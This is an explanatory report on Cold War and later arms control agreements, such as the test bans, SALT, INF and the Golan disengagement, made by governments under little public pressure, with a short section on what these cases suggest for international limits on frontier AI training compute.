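# Arms control agreements struck by governments facing little public pressure

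## What arms control is and which agreements are at issue

Arms control is military cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. This definition, which most writers still use, comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They started from the idea that the military relation between hostile states is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", since both would like to avoid a war that neither wants and to spend less on preparing for one. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints the passage.

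The definition is based on purpose, so it covers much more than disarmament. Two states practise arms control when they scrap missiles, keep troops away from a border, or agree on how their warships should operate near each other.

Voters and protesters took a close interest in some of these agreements. Governments with little to fear from their own public made others, either because the regime was closed or because hardly anyone outside a few ministries knew or cared about the issue. These governments sometimes complied with their agreements for decades and sometimes secretly violated them.

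Agreements of any kind are rare. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 since the earliest identifiable one in 1713, which is less than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. It is a generous count, too. It includes terms that victors imposed on the losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, though it leaves out anything that the parties never wrote down. Vaynman's explanation for the rarity is a familiar dilemma: both sides might gain from mutual restraint, but each would gain more by cheating while the other held back, and weapons programmes are often easy to hide. (Her book is mainly about timing, and argues that political upheaval inside one state makes an agreement with its rivals more likely.)

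### Treaties, pledges and understandings

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home. Three governments signed the 1963 test ban in Moscow on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October, according to the US Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

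A political agreement is also a negotiated text, but it is not legally binding. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme was one example, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

Governments can also limit arms without a common text, through parallel pledges in which each announces its own restraint, normally on condition that the other does the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in this way from late 1958 to 1961. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev answered with a similar list. The US Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Treaties and Agreements* classifies these pledges as "reciprocal unilateral commitments", politically binding and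 impossible to verify.

In a tacit understanding, each side notices that the other is holding back and does the same, without announcing it. For most of the 1960s the two superpowers left each other's spy satellites alone although no agreement required it, and they did not write the rule down until 1972. Vaynman expects informal restraint mostly between states that already believe their interests are aligned, because monitoring takes resources and such states see little need for it.

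A limit could move between legally binding and voluntary forms. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles, one of two produced by the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), ran for five years and was due to expire on 3 October 1977. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a reference page by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the United States declared on 23 September that it would keep honouring the limits if the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union made a matching declaration two days later. The two sides signed a second test ban in 1974 and did not ratify it until 1990, but in 1976 each separately announced that it would observe the limit. SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, never took effect, but according to the US Department of Defense both sides complied with it until 1986.

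So something other than ratification evidently made these limits hold. A treaty did usually provide some warning before a party left. SALT I required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the United States gave six months' notice before it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. By contrast, the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it was abandoning the testing moratorium and exploded a bomb on 1 September. But a notice requirement helps only when a government leaves openly, because one that intends to cheat will not give notice.

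### Verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies. States gather it in two main ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which need no access to the other side's territory. On-site inspection sends foreign or international inspectors to places where a breach could occur. Both 1972 SALT agreements relied on national technical means alone. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them.

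Governments' willingness to limit an activity depends heavily on whether sensors can detect it. The 1963 treaty is the standard example. Each side trusted its own instruments to detect a nuclear explosion in the air, under water or in space. A small underground explosion was harder to identify because it can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Western governments wanted on-site inspections. According to the US Department of State history, the Americans reduced their demand to a minimum of seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union refused to allow more than three. They never agreed on a number. The treaty banned tests in the three environments that both sides could monitor from outside and allowed underground testing to continue.

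Inspection costs money and can expose a country's military weaknesses. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it.

### How the Soviet Union was governed

The Soviet Union took part in nine of the twelve arrangements in the table below, so its form of government matters throughout. The Communist Party was the only legal party until 1990. Power lay with its Politburo, a committee of some one or two dozen senior officials, and above all with the General Secretary who led it. (Nikita Khrushchev, the leader who agreed to the 1963 test ban, had the title of First Secretary, and the Politburo was then called the Presidium.) A larger body, the Central Committee, formally elected both, but the leaders had a large say in who sat on it. Until 1989, citizens voting for the national legislature had only one candidate for each seat. State censors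 controlled newspapers, books and broadcasts, and kept nearly all military matters out of them. A Soviet leader who signed or broke an arms agreement therefore faced no rival party, contested election or hostile newspaper, though his colleagues could remove him, as they removed Khrushchev in October 1964.

### The cases

| Agreement | Parties | Date | What it limited | Means of checking | Outcome |
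|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Signed 1922 | Size and total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Notices of new construction; each side's own intelligence | Japan gave notice in 1934; lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Testing moratorium | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | 1958–1961 | All nuclear tests | Each side's own instruments | Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |
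| Antarctic Treaty | Twelve original parties, including the United States and the Soviet Union | Signed 1959, in force 1961 | Bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Right to inspect any station at any time | In force |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | United States, Britain, Soviet Union; later most states | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | National technical means | In force |
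| Biological Weapons Convention | United States, Britain, Soviet Union; later most states | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspections | In force; the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | United States, Soviet Union | 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines | National technical means | Expired in 1977; both sides pledged to go on observing it |
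| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | 1972 | Missile defences: two sites each, then one | National technical means | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | United States, Soviet Union | 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres by warships and aircraft | Reports through naval attachés; yearly meetings | Still operating in 2021 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | Signed 1974, in force 1990 | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | National technical means; from 1990 also measurements at the test site | In force |
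| Israel–Syria disengagement | Israel, Syria | 1974 | Troops and weapons on the Golan Heights | UN observer force | Israeli troops entered the buffer zone in December 2024; Syria still affirms the agreement |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | Signed 1987, in force 1988 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection and national technical means | United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of a breach |
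| Border agreements | China; Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | 1996 and 1997 | Troops and exercises within 100 km of the border | Data exchange and mutual inspections | Still operating in 2025 |

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences on the reasoning that a state which could shoot down incoming missiles might strike first and survive the reply, so each side agreed to leave itself open to retaliation. The companion agreement on offensive missiles froze unequal numbers of land-based launchers, which the US Department of Defense puts at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those still under construction.

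The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with collisions and near-collisions between ships and aircraft that were shadowing one another. Smith's encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, explains that naval staffs settled it in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that it did not limit the size of either fleet. The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, and the US Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports that officers met that May to review the past year's encounters.

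On the Chinese border, the 1997 ceiling was 130,400 personnel for each side within a strip more than 7,000 kilometres long, according to the website Our China Story (2025). The ceiling applied to land, air and air defence forces. Russian government experts told a news agency at the time that it excluded long-range aircraft, strategic missiles and the navy (cited in Business Standard, 1997). The original term ran out at the end of 2020, with an option to extend, and the five states were still holding review meetings in 2025. The evidence that they comply is thin. Central Asian Light's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* reports that troop levels are below the limits, but its source is the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan, and Russia is a party to the agreement.

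The Golan agreement is the one most openly in doubt. It ended the fighting between Israel and Syria that followed the 1973 war and set up a buffer zone under UN observers. Their present mandate runs to 31 December 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council extends critical stabilisation force in Syria* (2026). Israeli troops moved into the zone after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Gungor (2026) reports in *UN calls on Israel to abide by 1974 Disengagement Agreement* that a UN envoy called in October for the violations to end. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, has reaffirmed the agreement and wants Israel to withdraw, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Syria's insistence on pre-1967 borders blocks path forward with Israel*.

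The last column of the table does not show which governments complied with their agreements. The two Cold War treaties that ended by formal withdrawal, the ABM and INF treaties, ended when the United States left. The Soviet Union never left the Biological Weapons Convention, but it ran an enormous biological weapons programme while it was a member.

### The question for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it does well on vast quantities of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which is more than 10^25 for the largest models. Training on that scale requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which is why proposals for international limits on AI often limit training compute. Similarly, the negotiators of SALT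 I were worried about warheads but counted launchers, because satellites could photograph missile silos.

Nobody could have forced the parties to keep the agreements in the table. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, observes that states can do little to hold a violator to account without a global police force, and NTI notes that SALT I had no mechanism for dealing with non-compliance. Yet several of the limits held for decades between governments that distrusted each other and had little reason to worry about their own voters. Each side may have kept to a limit because it expected the other to drop it otherwise, or because it expected to be caught. Officials and officers at home may have been able to punish a leader who broke a promise, and private channels may have settled complaints before they became reasons to quit. The governments of the United States and China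 held talks on AI in 2026. If they are ever to limit frontier AI by agreement, it matters which of these mechanisms kept the earlier limits in place, because one that worked for missile silos may depend on features of silos that software lacks.

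## What it means for a government to face little public pressure

A government is insulated when its leaders expect little punishment or reward from the general public for signing, keeping or breaking a given agreement. The definition uses leaders' expectations because a leader who fears the voters will act much the same whether or not that fear is justified. It also applies to one government and one agreement at a time. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the SALT II treaty in 1979, but only President Carter had to worry about public opinion.

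Public pressure means demands from outside the governing elite, for or against an agreement, that leaders believe could harm them. People often confuse three reasons why it may be missing. In a closed regime, citizens may know and care about an agreement but have no safe way to punish the leader over it. When an issue is obscure, voters could punish the leader but don't care enough. And when a government keeps an agreement secret, even voters who would be furious can do nothing, because they don't know it exists.

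A government faces public pressure over an agreement only if the public knows about it, cares about it, and can punish the government for it. How long a government stays insulated depends partly on which of these conditions is missing. A closed regime may survive for decades, but an obscure issue can attract wide attention within a week, and a single leak can expose a secret agreement.

Closed regimes and obscure issues don't always go together:

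| | Issue that many people followed | Issue that few people followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Open regime** | United States: SALT II (1979) | United States: New START (2010) |
| **Closed regime** | Syria: disengagement on the Golan Heights (1974) | Soviet Union: Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) |

New START, a treaty with Russia that capped each side's deployed long-range nuclear warheads at 1,550, is a good example of a democracy making a deal under little public pressure. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) cites a poll from just before the Senate voted on the treaty in December 2010, in which 52% of Americans had heard only "a little" about it and 31% had heard nothing at all. So at most 17% had heard a lot, compared with 38% who had heard a lot about that month's argument over tax cuts, according to Pew Research Center's *Mixed Views on Tax Cuts, Support for START*.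 Gallup's *In U.S., Majority Supports Ratification of START Treaty* (2010) found 51% in favour, 30% against and only 19% with no opinion, but that majority is poor evidence of public pressure, because people will answer a pollster's question about a treaty they have barely heard of.

SALT II was different. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, writes that once the strength of public opposition became clear in 1979, even senators who sympathised with the treaty were glad to avoid a vote. (One poll from that year found only 20% in support, but it came from the Committee on the Present Danger, which was campaigning against the treaty.)

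The Syrian entry is a judgement, since there was no independent polling under Hafez al-Assad. But Syria had lost the Golan in 1967 and fought a war to recover it in 1973, so Syrians almost certainly cared where the troops stopped.

### Pressure for an agreement and pressure against it

The public can push a government towards an agreement as well as away from one. Miller describes Americans of the Cold War as afraid of both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and says the political mood depended on which fear was stronger. In 1972, while critics attacked him over Vietnam, Richard Nixon wanted to look like a peacemaker, and SALT I helped him do so. By 1984 a large movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons, but this pressure did not produce an agreement because the Reagan administration was more interested in deploying new weapons.

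A government that faces little public pressure can sign an arms control agreement that a hostile public would have blocked. It can also break an agreement that a supportive public would have defended, or never negotiate one at all. The lack of pressure therefore makes agreements easier to reach but does not by itself make them last.

### The price of ratification

President Barack Obama had little to fear from the public over New START, but winning Senate approval was still expensive. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so he had to find at least nine Republican votes. In May 2010 he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal, and by November he had raised this to about $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator he had tried hardest to win over, withdrew his support anyway. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty, and it passed by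 71 votes to 26. No senator had voted against SORT, a broadly similar treaty with Russia that President George W. Bush signed in 2002, which had looser limits and no new inspection rules.

Kreps and colleagues explain the difference with a formal model. Every politician in it weighs military spending against everything else the country could buy. Let m be the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, f the rival's share, and g the value a politician places on international influence. The politician's satisfaction is then

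(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

The first part is what remains for civilian use, and the second grows as the country outspends its rival. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one. Suppose the country spends a fifth of its resources on the military and the rival a tenth. A politician with a g of 0.9 would be content with that, but one with a g of 0.4 would rather spend only a tenth, even if the rival cut nothing.

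Dovish presidents find it harder to convince the Senate that an arms control treaty is safe. Most senators can't judge for themselves whether Russia will comply. If a hawkish president signs, they can infer that the deal is probably safe, because a hawk wouldn't otherwise agree to cuts, whereas a dove might sign even if it weren't. Senators therefore look to a colleague who specialises in defence and knows roughly what the president knows. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than the rest of the Senate, so a president who wants deep cuts has to offer them something in return. This is usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover, because a senator who traded a view on nuclear safety for an unrelated favour would look corrupt.

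Kreps and colleagues call this extra cost the ratification premium. They find that an endorsement is still informative when everybody knows that the president gave something in return for it, because the specialist would demand more for backing a dangerous treaty than a safe one, and the other senators can see what the president gave.

They find the same pattern in the two SALT agreements. Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, a new submarine and a new bomber in return for supporting SALT I. But his adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do anyway" what it had promised. For SALT II, Carter had to win over Sam Nunn, a hawkish senator from his own party. Nunn wanted military spending to rise by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and Carter had asked for 3%. Carter announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December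 1979. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

The comparison rests on only two pairs of treaties, and in each pair the Democrat also faced worse relations with Moscow. Russia had invaded Georgia two years before the New START vote, and senators might have demanded more from any president after that. The invasion of Afghanistan can't explain Nunn's demands, though, because he made them in July and August, before it began. The comparison is decent evidence that doves have to concede more than hawks, but it can't show how much of the $85 billion was due to Obama's dovishness.

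A leader with no senate to satisfy would avoid the premium. This would help arms control as well as the budget, because the premium often consists of weapons in categories the treaty doesn't cover, which offset part of the cuts. Such a leader could also agree to deeper cuts than a hawkish specialist would accept. But the country would lose a useful check. In the model, the Senate's suspicion stops a dovish president from giving up weapons in a deal with a rival who intends to cheat.

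### Agreements that never reached a vote

Miller is more pessimistic than Kreps and colleagues, who think a president can often overcome domestic opposition by making concessions. Miller describes a series of obstacles, starting with bargaining among government departments and continuing through the Senate, elections and public opinion. He argues that any agreement that gets past all of them will be modest, because an ambitious one would have failed along the way.

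His best examples are agreements that presidents gave up on. John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a partial ban in 1963 because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs. Nixon did not pursue a ban on missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, partly because the Pentagon strongly opposed it. Kreps and colleagues mention the abandoned warhead ban in their account of SALT I, but the four cases they compare are all agreements that presidents signed. Their method therefore probably understates how much domestic politics hinders arms control, since presidents give up on the most politically difficult agreements before signing them.

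Elections also take time away from negotiation. Gerald Ford put a nearly finished SALT II on hold in 1976 while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination, and later regretted it. Miller estimates that each new administration loses about a year reviewing its predecessor's policy, so up to two years in every four may be bad for negotiation.

An insulated government avoids elections and swings in public opinion, but its ministries and generals still have to agree among themselves. Miller suspected that domestic politics constrained the Soviet Union just as much, although little was known about Soviet domestic politics when he was writing. He mentions a private Soviet claim that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to obtain the 1974 Vladivostok accord, an outline for SALT II, and so could not easily depart from it. The claim may have been true, but it was also a convenient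 thing to tell the Carter administration, which in March 1977 was asking for a very different deal.

### Dictators who fear riots

If Brezhnev was constrained by his colleagues, the division between open and closed regimes is less sharp than the table suggests. Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, review research that found democratic and autocratic leaders can often face similar levels of domestic constraint. They propose that a country's institutions set a default level, generally higher in democracies, which leaders can then adjust. An autocrat can raise it by letting protests over a foreign dispute grow until backing down becomes dangerous, and an elected president can lower it by acting in secret. But democratic and autocratic leaders can't make these adjustments "with equal ease, frequency, or risk", and Hyde and Saunders conclude that regime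 type still matters a great deal.

Even a dictator who fears riots may therefore be insulated from the public on a particular agreement. In June 1962, workers in the Soviet city of Novocherkassk struck and marched over food prices and pay, and soldiers shot more than twenty of them dead. The leadership was worried enough to send members of the Presidium to the city. In October, Khrushchev announced over the radio that he was withdrawing the nuclear missiles he had just installed in Cuba, and no comparable crowd gathered. Soviet citizens knew about the withdrawal and some surely cared, but there is little sign that he expected unrest over it. He was insulated from the public on the missiles, though not on food prices. An autocrat who did expect riots over an arms agreement would fail the third test and not count as insulated, however closed the regime.

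### A secret promise by a democracy

Khrushchev's announcement ended the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States publicly gave only a vague promise not to invade Cuba, but President Kennedy had privately sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months. This was an extreme case of an executive agreement, which a president makes without asking the Senate to approve a treaty, because Kennedy kept it secret and never submitted it to Congress. Executive agreements need not be secret. Nixon submitted the SALT I limits on offensive missiles to both houses of Congress as an executive agreement, and both approved it.

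Khrushchev sent a letter to confirm the deal over the missiles in Turkey, and Robert Kennedy handed it back. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) quotes Kennedy as explaining that such a document "could cause irreparable harm to my political career in the future". In *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he told Dobrynin at the same meeting that there could never be "any kind of a deal" over the Turkish bases. The later evidence supports Dobrynin. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that Kennedy's diaries had described the missiles as part of the deal and that he had cut those passages.

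The trade fails only the first of the three tests, because Americans didn't know about it. They cared about Cuba as much as they have ever cared about a foreign crisis, and they could punish the Kennedys at the polls. The president worked hard to keep the trade secret. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he misled three former presidents about the terms and secretly edited a magazine article that accused his UN ambassador of wanting to trade away the bases.

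Secrecy spared Kennedy a fight in the Senate, but his administration still had to disguise the withdrawal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey and win the Turkish military's support. The National Security Archive (2023) describes how his officials presented the withdrawal as "modernization", with submarines carrying newer Polaris missiles replacing the Jupiters. They also removed the missiles from Italy, which Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed, so that the withdrawal from Turkey would attract less notice. The Turkish foreign minister had accepted the plan by January 1963, but his generals had the final word, and the White House reversed planned cuts in military aid to win them over. This looks a lot like a concession made to secure ratification, except that it went to another country's military.

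The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, just under six months after Kennedy secretly promised to remove the missiles. No American voter or senator could have held him to the promise, and Moscow had only his brother's word. If Kennedy had gone back on it, Khrushchev could have revealed the trade, but he would have had little beyond Soviet papers to prove it. Keeping the promise also sacrificed little militarily, since the Jupiters were obsolete and vulnerable to attack. The trade had to stay secret for only a few months before the missiles were gone. A limit meant to last for years is harder to hide, because any of the officers who carry it out or the officials who monitor it might talk.

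## How much public pressure lay behind the nuclear test bans

Millions of people in the West and Japan feared nuclear testing, and some of them marched against it. Public pressure was strong in the United States and Britain before the test ban treaty of 1963, and weak in both superpowers when they signed the treaty of 1974. The Soviet government felt hardly any until 1989. Writers on arms control often describe the bans as bargains between elites, because a few leaders, diplomats and physicists worked them out in private, but the bans show how insulated governments behave only where public pressure was weak.

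### Fallout and the moratorium

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. An American test in the Pacific in 1954 was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected. It scattered radioactive dust, or fallout, over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, denied that fallout harmed anyone, though its own studies had raised doubts about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that enters food and collects in bones and teeth. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a survey that found 50 times as much strontium-90 in the teeth of St. Louis children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950.

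President Dwight Eisenhower had noticed the alarm by May 1954, when he told his National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the country could lose its major allies if it refused arms control. Both men were thinking mainly of opinion abroad. At home, Adlai Stevenson called for a test ban while running against Eisenhower in 1956, and lost heavily.

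The Soviet Union put pressure on Washington in March 1958 by announcing that it would stop testing if the West did too. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year, starting when treaty talks opened on 31 October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through a last round of tests before the deadline.

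The moratorium that followed was loose. Eisenhower let his pledge lapse at the end of 1959 and declared the United States free to test, but he didn't test. His officials kept reminding one another how unpopular testing would be.

By the summer of 1961 the military on both sides was pressing to resume testing, and a crisis over Berlin strengthened its case. In early August Kennedy told his advisers that the United States "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he was worried about the reaction at the United Nations, and the tests being prepared were planned for 1962 at the earliest. Khrushchev resumed testing first, on 1 September. After the third Soviet test, a few days later, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume, and the first American explosion followed on 15 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, although the UN General Assembly had urged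 it not to.

The American and Soviet leaders were under similar pressure from their generals, but the American leader, who had to consider public opinion, held back from testing longer. This suggests that public opinion may have mattered, though the Soviet Union also had more to gain from testing because it had carried out about 70 tests, compared with nearly 200 by the United States.

Protest in America was growing by late 1961. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) reports that an estimated 50,000 women in 60 cities went on a one-day strike on 1 November. When Kennedy approved new atmospheric tests the following April, he asked that one that might produce a photogenic mushroom cloud over Nevada be left until the end of the series.

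### Three inspections or seven

Meanwhile, the treaty talks had stalled over inspections for underground tests. In 1960 the Western governments proposed inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, about 20 a year. The figures below show how the two sides' positions then changed. They come from Burr and Montford, except the American figure for February 1963, which is from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

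| Date | Inspections a year the West asked for | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The early American figures were partly based on a mistake. In late 1958 the US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests studied some new underground explosions and concluded that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had assumed, which meant more tremors to inspect. Soviet scientists rightly objected, but the Air Force's work was so secret that the Americans took years to find the error.

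American opponents of a ban also had a theory of how a country could cheat. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, an effect called decoupling. In principle, a 100-kiloton test could look like a half-kiloton one, but making the cavity would be difficult. Even a 10-kiloton test needed a hole of about a million cubic metres, equal to a cube 100 metres on each side.

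Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspection in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962. He claimed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter backed him up. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five, but in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

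Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and did not come from technical experts. Khrushchev faced a trade-off between transparency and security, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion was reasonable, since Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to get observers into a closed country.

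The public had little influence on these numbers. How far Kennedy could lower them depended on the Joint Chiefs and on conservative senators who demanded a foolproof system.

### The treaty of 1963

A ban that left out underground tests would need no inspectors. The West had proposed one in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused each time. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, speaking in East Berlin, Khrushchev endorsed the limited ban. When the American and British negotiators reached Moscow two weeks later, he withdrew his offer of inspections, and the two sides agreed on a text before the end of the month.

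Kennedy still had to get the treaty through the Senate. The Joint Chiefs could have defeated it by testifying against it, and they agreed to support it only if he met their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. He also promised to keep the country ready to resume atmospheric tests. That programme lasted until 1993 and alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion, an early example of the kind of concession Obama later made for New START.

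Burr and Montford write that the treaty "enjoyed wide public approval" by the time the Senate passed it by 80 votes to 19, and they credit both years of campaigning by activists and the White House's efforts. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 opinion surveys with American decisions on four arms control initiatives, including this one. He found that a position with less than 50% support rarely influenced decision-makers, while one with 60 to 69% could prevail even against powerful government departments. Voters could easily want an end to fallout without having an opinion on the details of inspections, since Graham also found that Americans were about twice as aware of nuclear weapons as of negotiations to limit them.

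The three original parties to the treaty have not tested in the atmosphere since. They were less careful about its ban on underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's own borders, and debris from a Soviet explosion in January 1965 reached as far as Japan. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

### Protest, crisis and private channels

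The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters most of the credit for the test bans. He argues in *The Power of Protest* that officials at first saw nuclear weapons as a useful addition to their armed forces and accepted limits only because a mass movement demanded them. According to the Wilson Center, he attributes both the 1958 testing moratorium and Kennedy's signing of the 1963 test ban treaty to public pressure.

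The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that protest was a significant reason for American decisions to seek talks on strategic arms. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), he says that Eisenhower favoured other proposals over a test ban, but American and foreign protest together forced testing to the top of the agenda. In his account, protesters had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began, but they could help again at the end by supporting a president who needed votes in the Senate.

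Knopf's account fits the records better than Wittner's. American officials discussed public opinion constantly when deciding whether to test or negotiate, but much less when deciding which terms to accept.

Others think the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both leaders into an agreement. The timing supports this view, since Khrushchev accepted inspections less than two months after the crisis ended. But the crisis can't explain the moratorium or the West's earlier offers of a limited ban.

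Both governments also expected to gain from a treaty. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, advised Kennedy that a complete ban would probably preserve an American lead in warhead design, and that a limited one would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on China, which was about to build its own bomb. Khrushchev had quarrelled with China and wanted to isolate it. His foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador at a party that the treaty would be a way to call Beijing to account after its first test.

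These explanations are hard to separate by looking at the treaty itself. It banned the tests that caused most of the fallout, as the protesters wanted, and each government could also detect those tests without inspectors.

From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from East and West to discuss nuclear weapons, usually without publicity. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a community of American experts had worked out the theory of arms control and spread it to their Soviet counterparts. Some of these experts met in a Harvard–MIT seminar, whose members around 1960 included Schelling, Halperin and Kissinger.

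In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Matthew Evangelista, who used Soviet archives for his book *Unarmed Forces*, lists popular activism as a force for restraint mainly in the United States. In the Soviet Union, he writes, respect for scientists gave them privileged access to the leadership. He cites a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, which credited Pugwash proposals with the test ban and five other treaties. The report is weaker evidence than it looks, because Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

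Access to leaders did not guarantee influence either. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note in July 1961 asking him not to resume testing. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues and resumed testing within two months.

Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and a leading campaigner for disarmament, also took part in private diplomacy. From 1962 he met Khrushchev secretly several times to try to get past the argument over inspections. Kennedy's speech at American University included some of Cousins's language.

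None of these accounts describes a Soviet public that wanted a test ban and could punish Khrushchev for refusing one. He cared about opinion in other countries, and told the Western negotiators that a limited ban would satisfy it. But he would defy that opinion when he wanted a bomb, as he had with the 50-megaton test. Of the governments that negotiated the 1963 treaty, therefore, only the Soviet one was insulated from its own public.

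### The threshold treaty of 1974

By 1974 testing had gone underground and most people had stopped thinking about it. In an essay republished by ZNetwork, Wittner accepts that popular pressure to halt testing declined once fallout was no longer a major concern. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that activists were tired after a decade of campaigning, and that many had moved on to opposing the Vietnam War.

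Nixon and Brezhnev had hoped to sign a strategic arms agreement at their Moscow summit that summer, but neither could get his own officials to agree on one. They wanted something to show for the meeting, and quickly settled on a limit on the size of underground tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the number was chosen. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Kissinger learned overnight that the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150, so Kissinger raised the offer.

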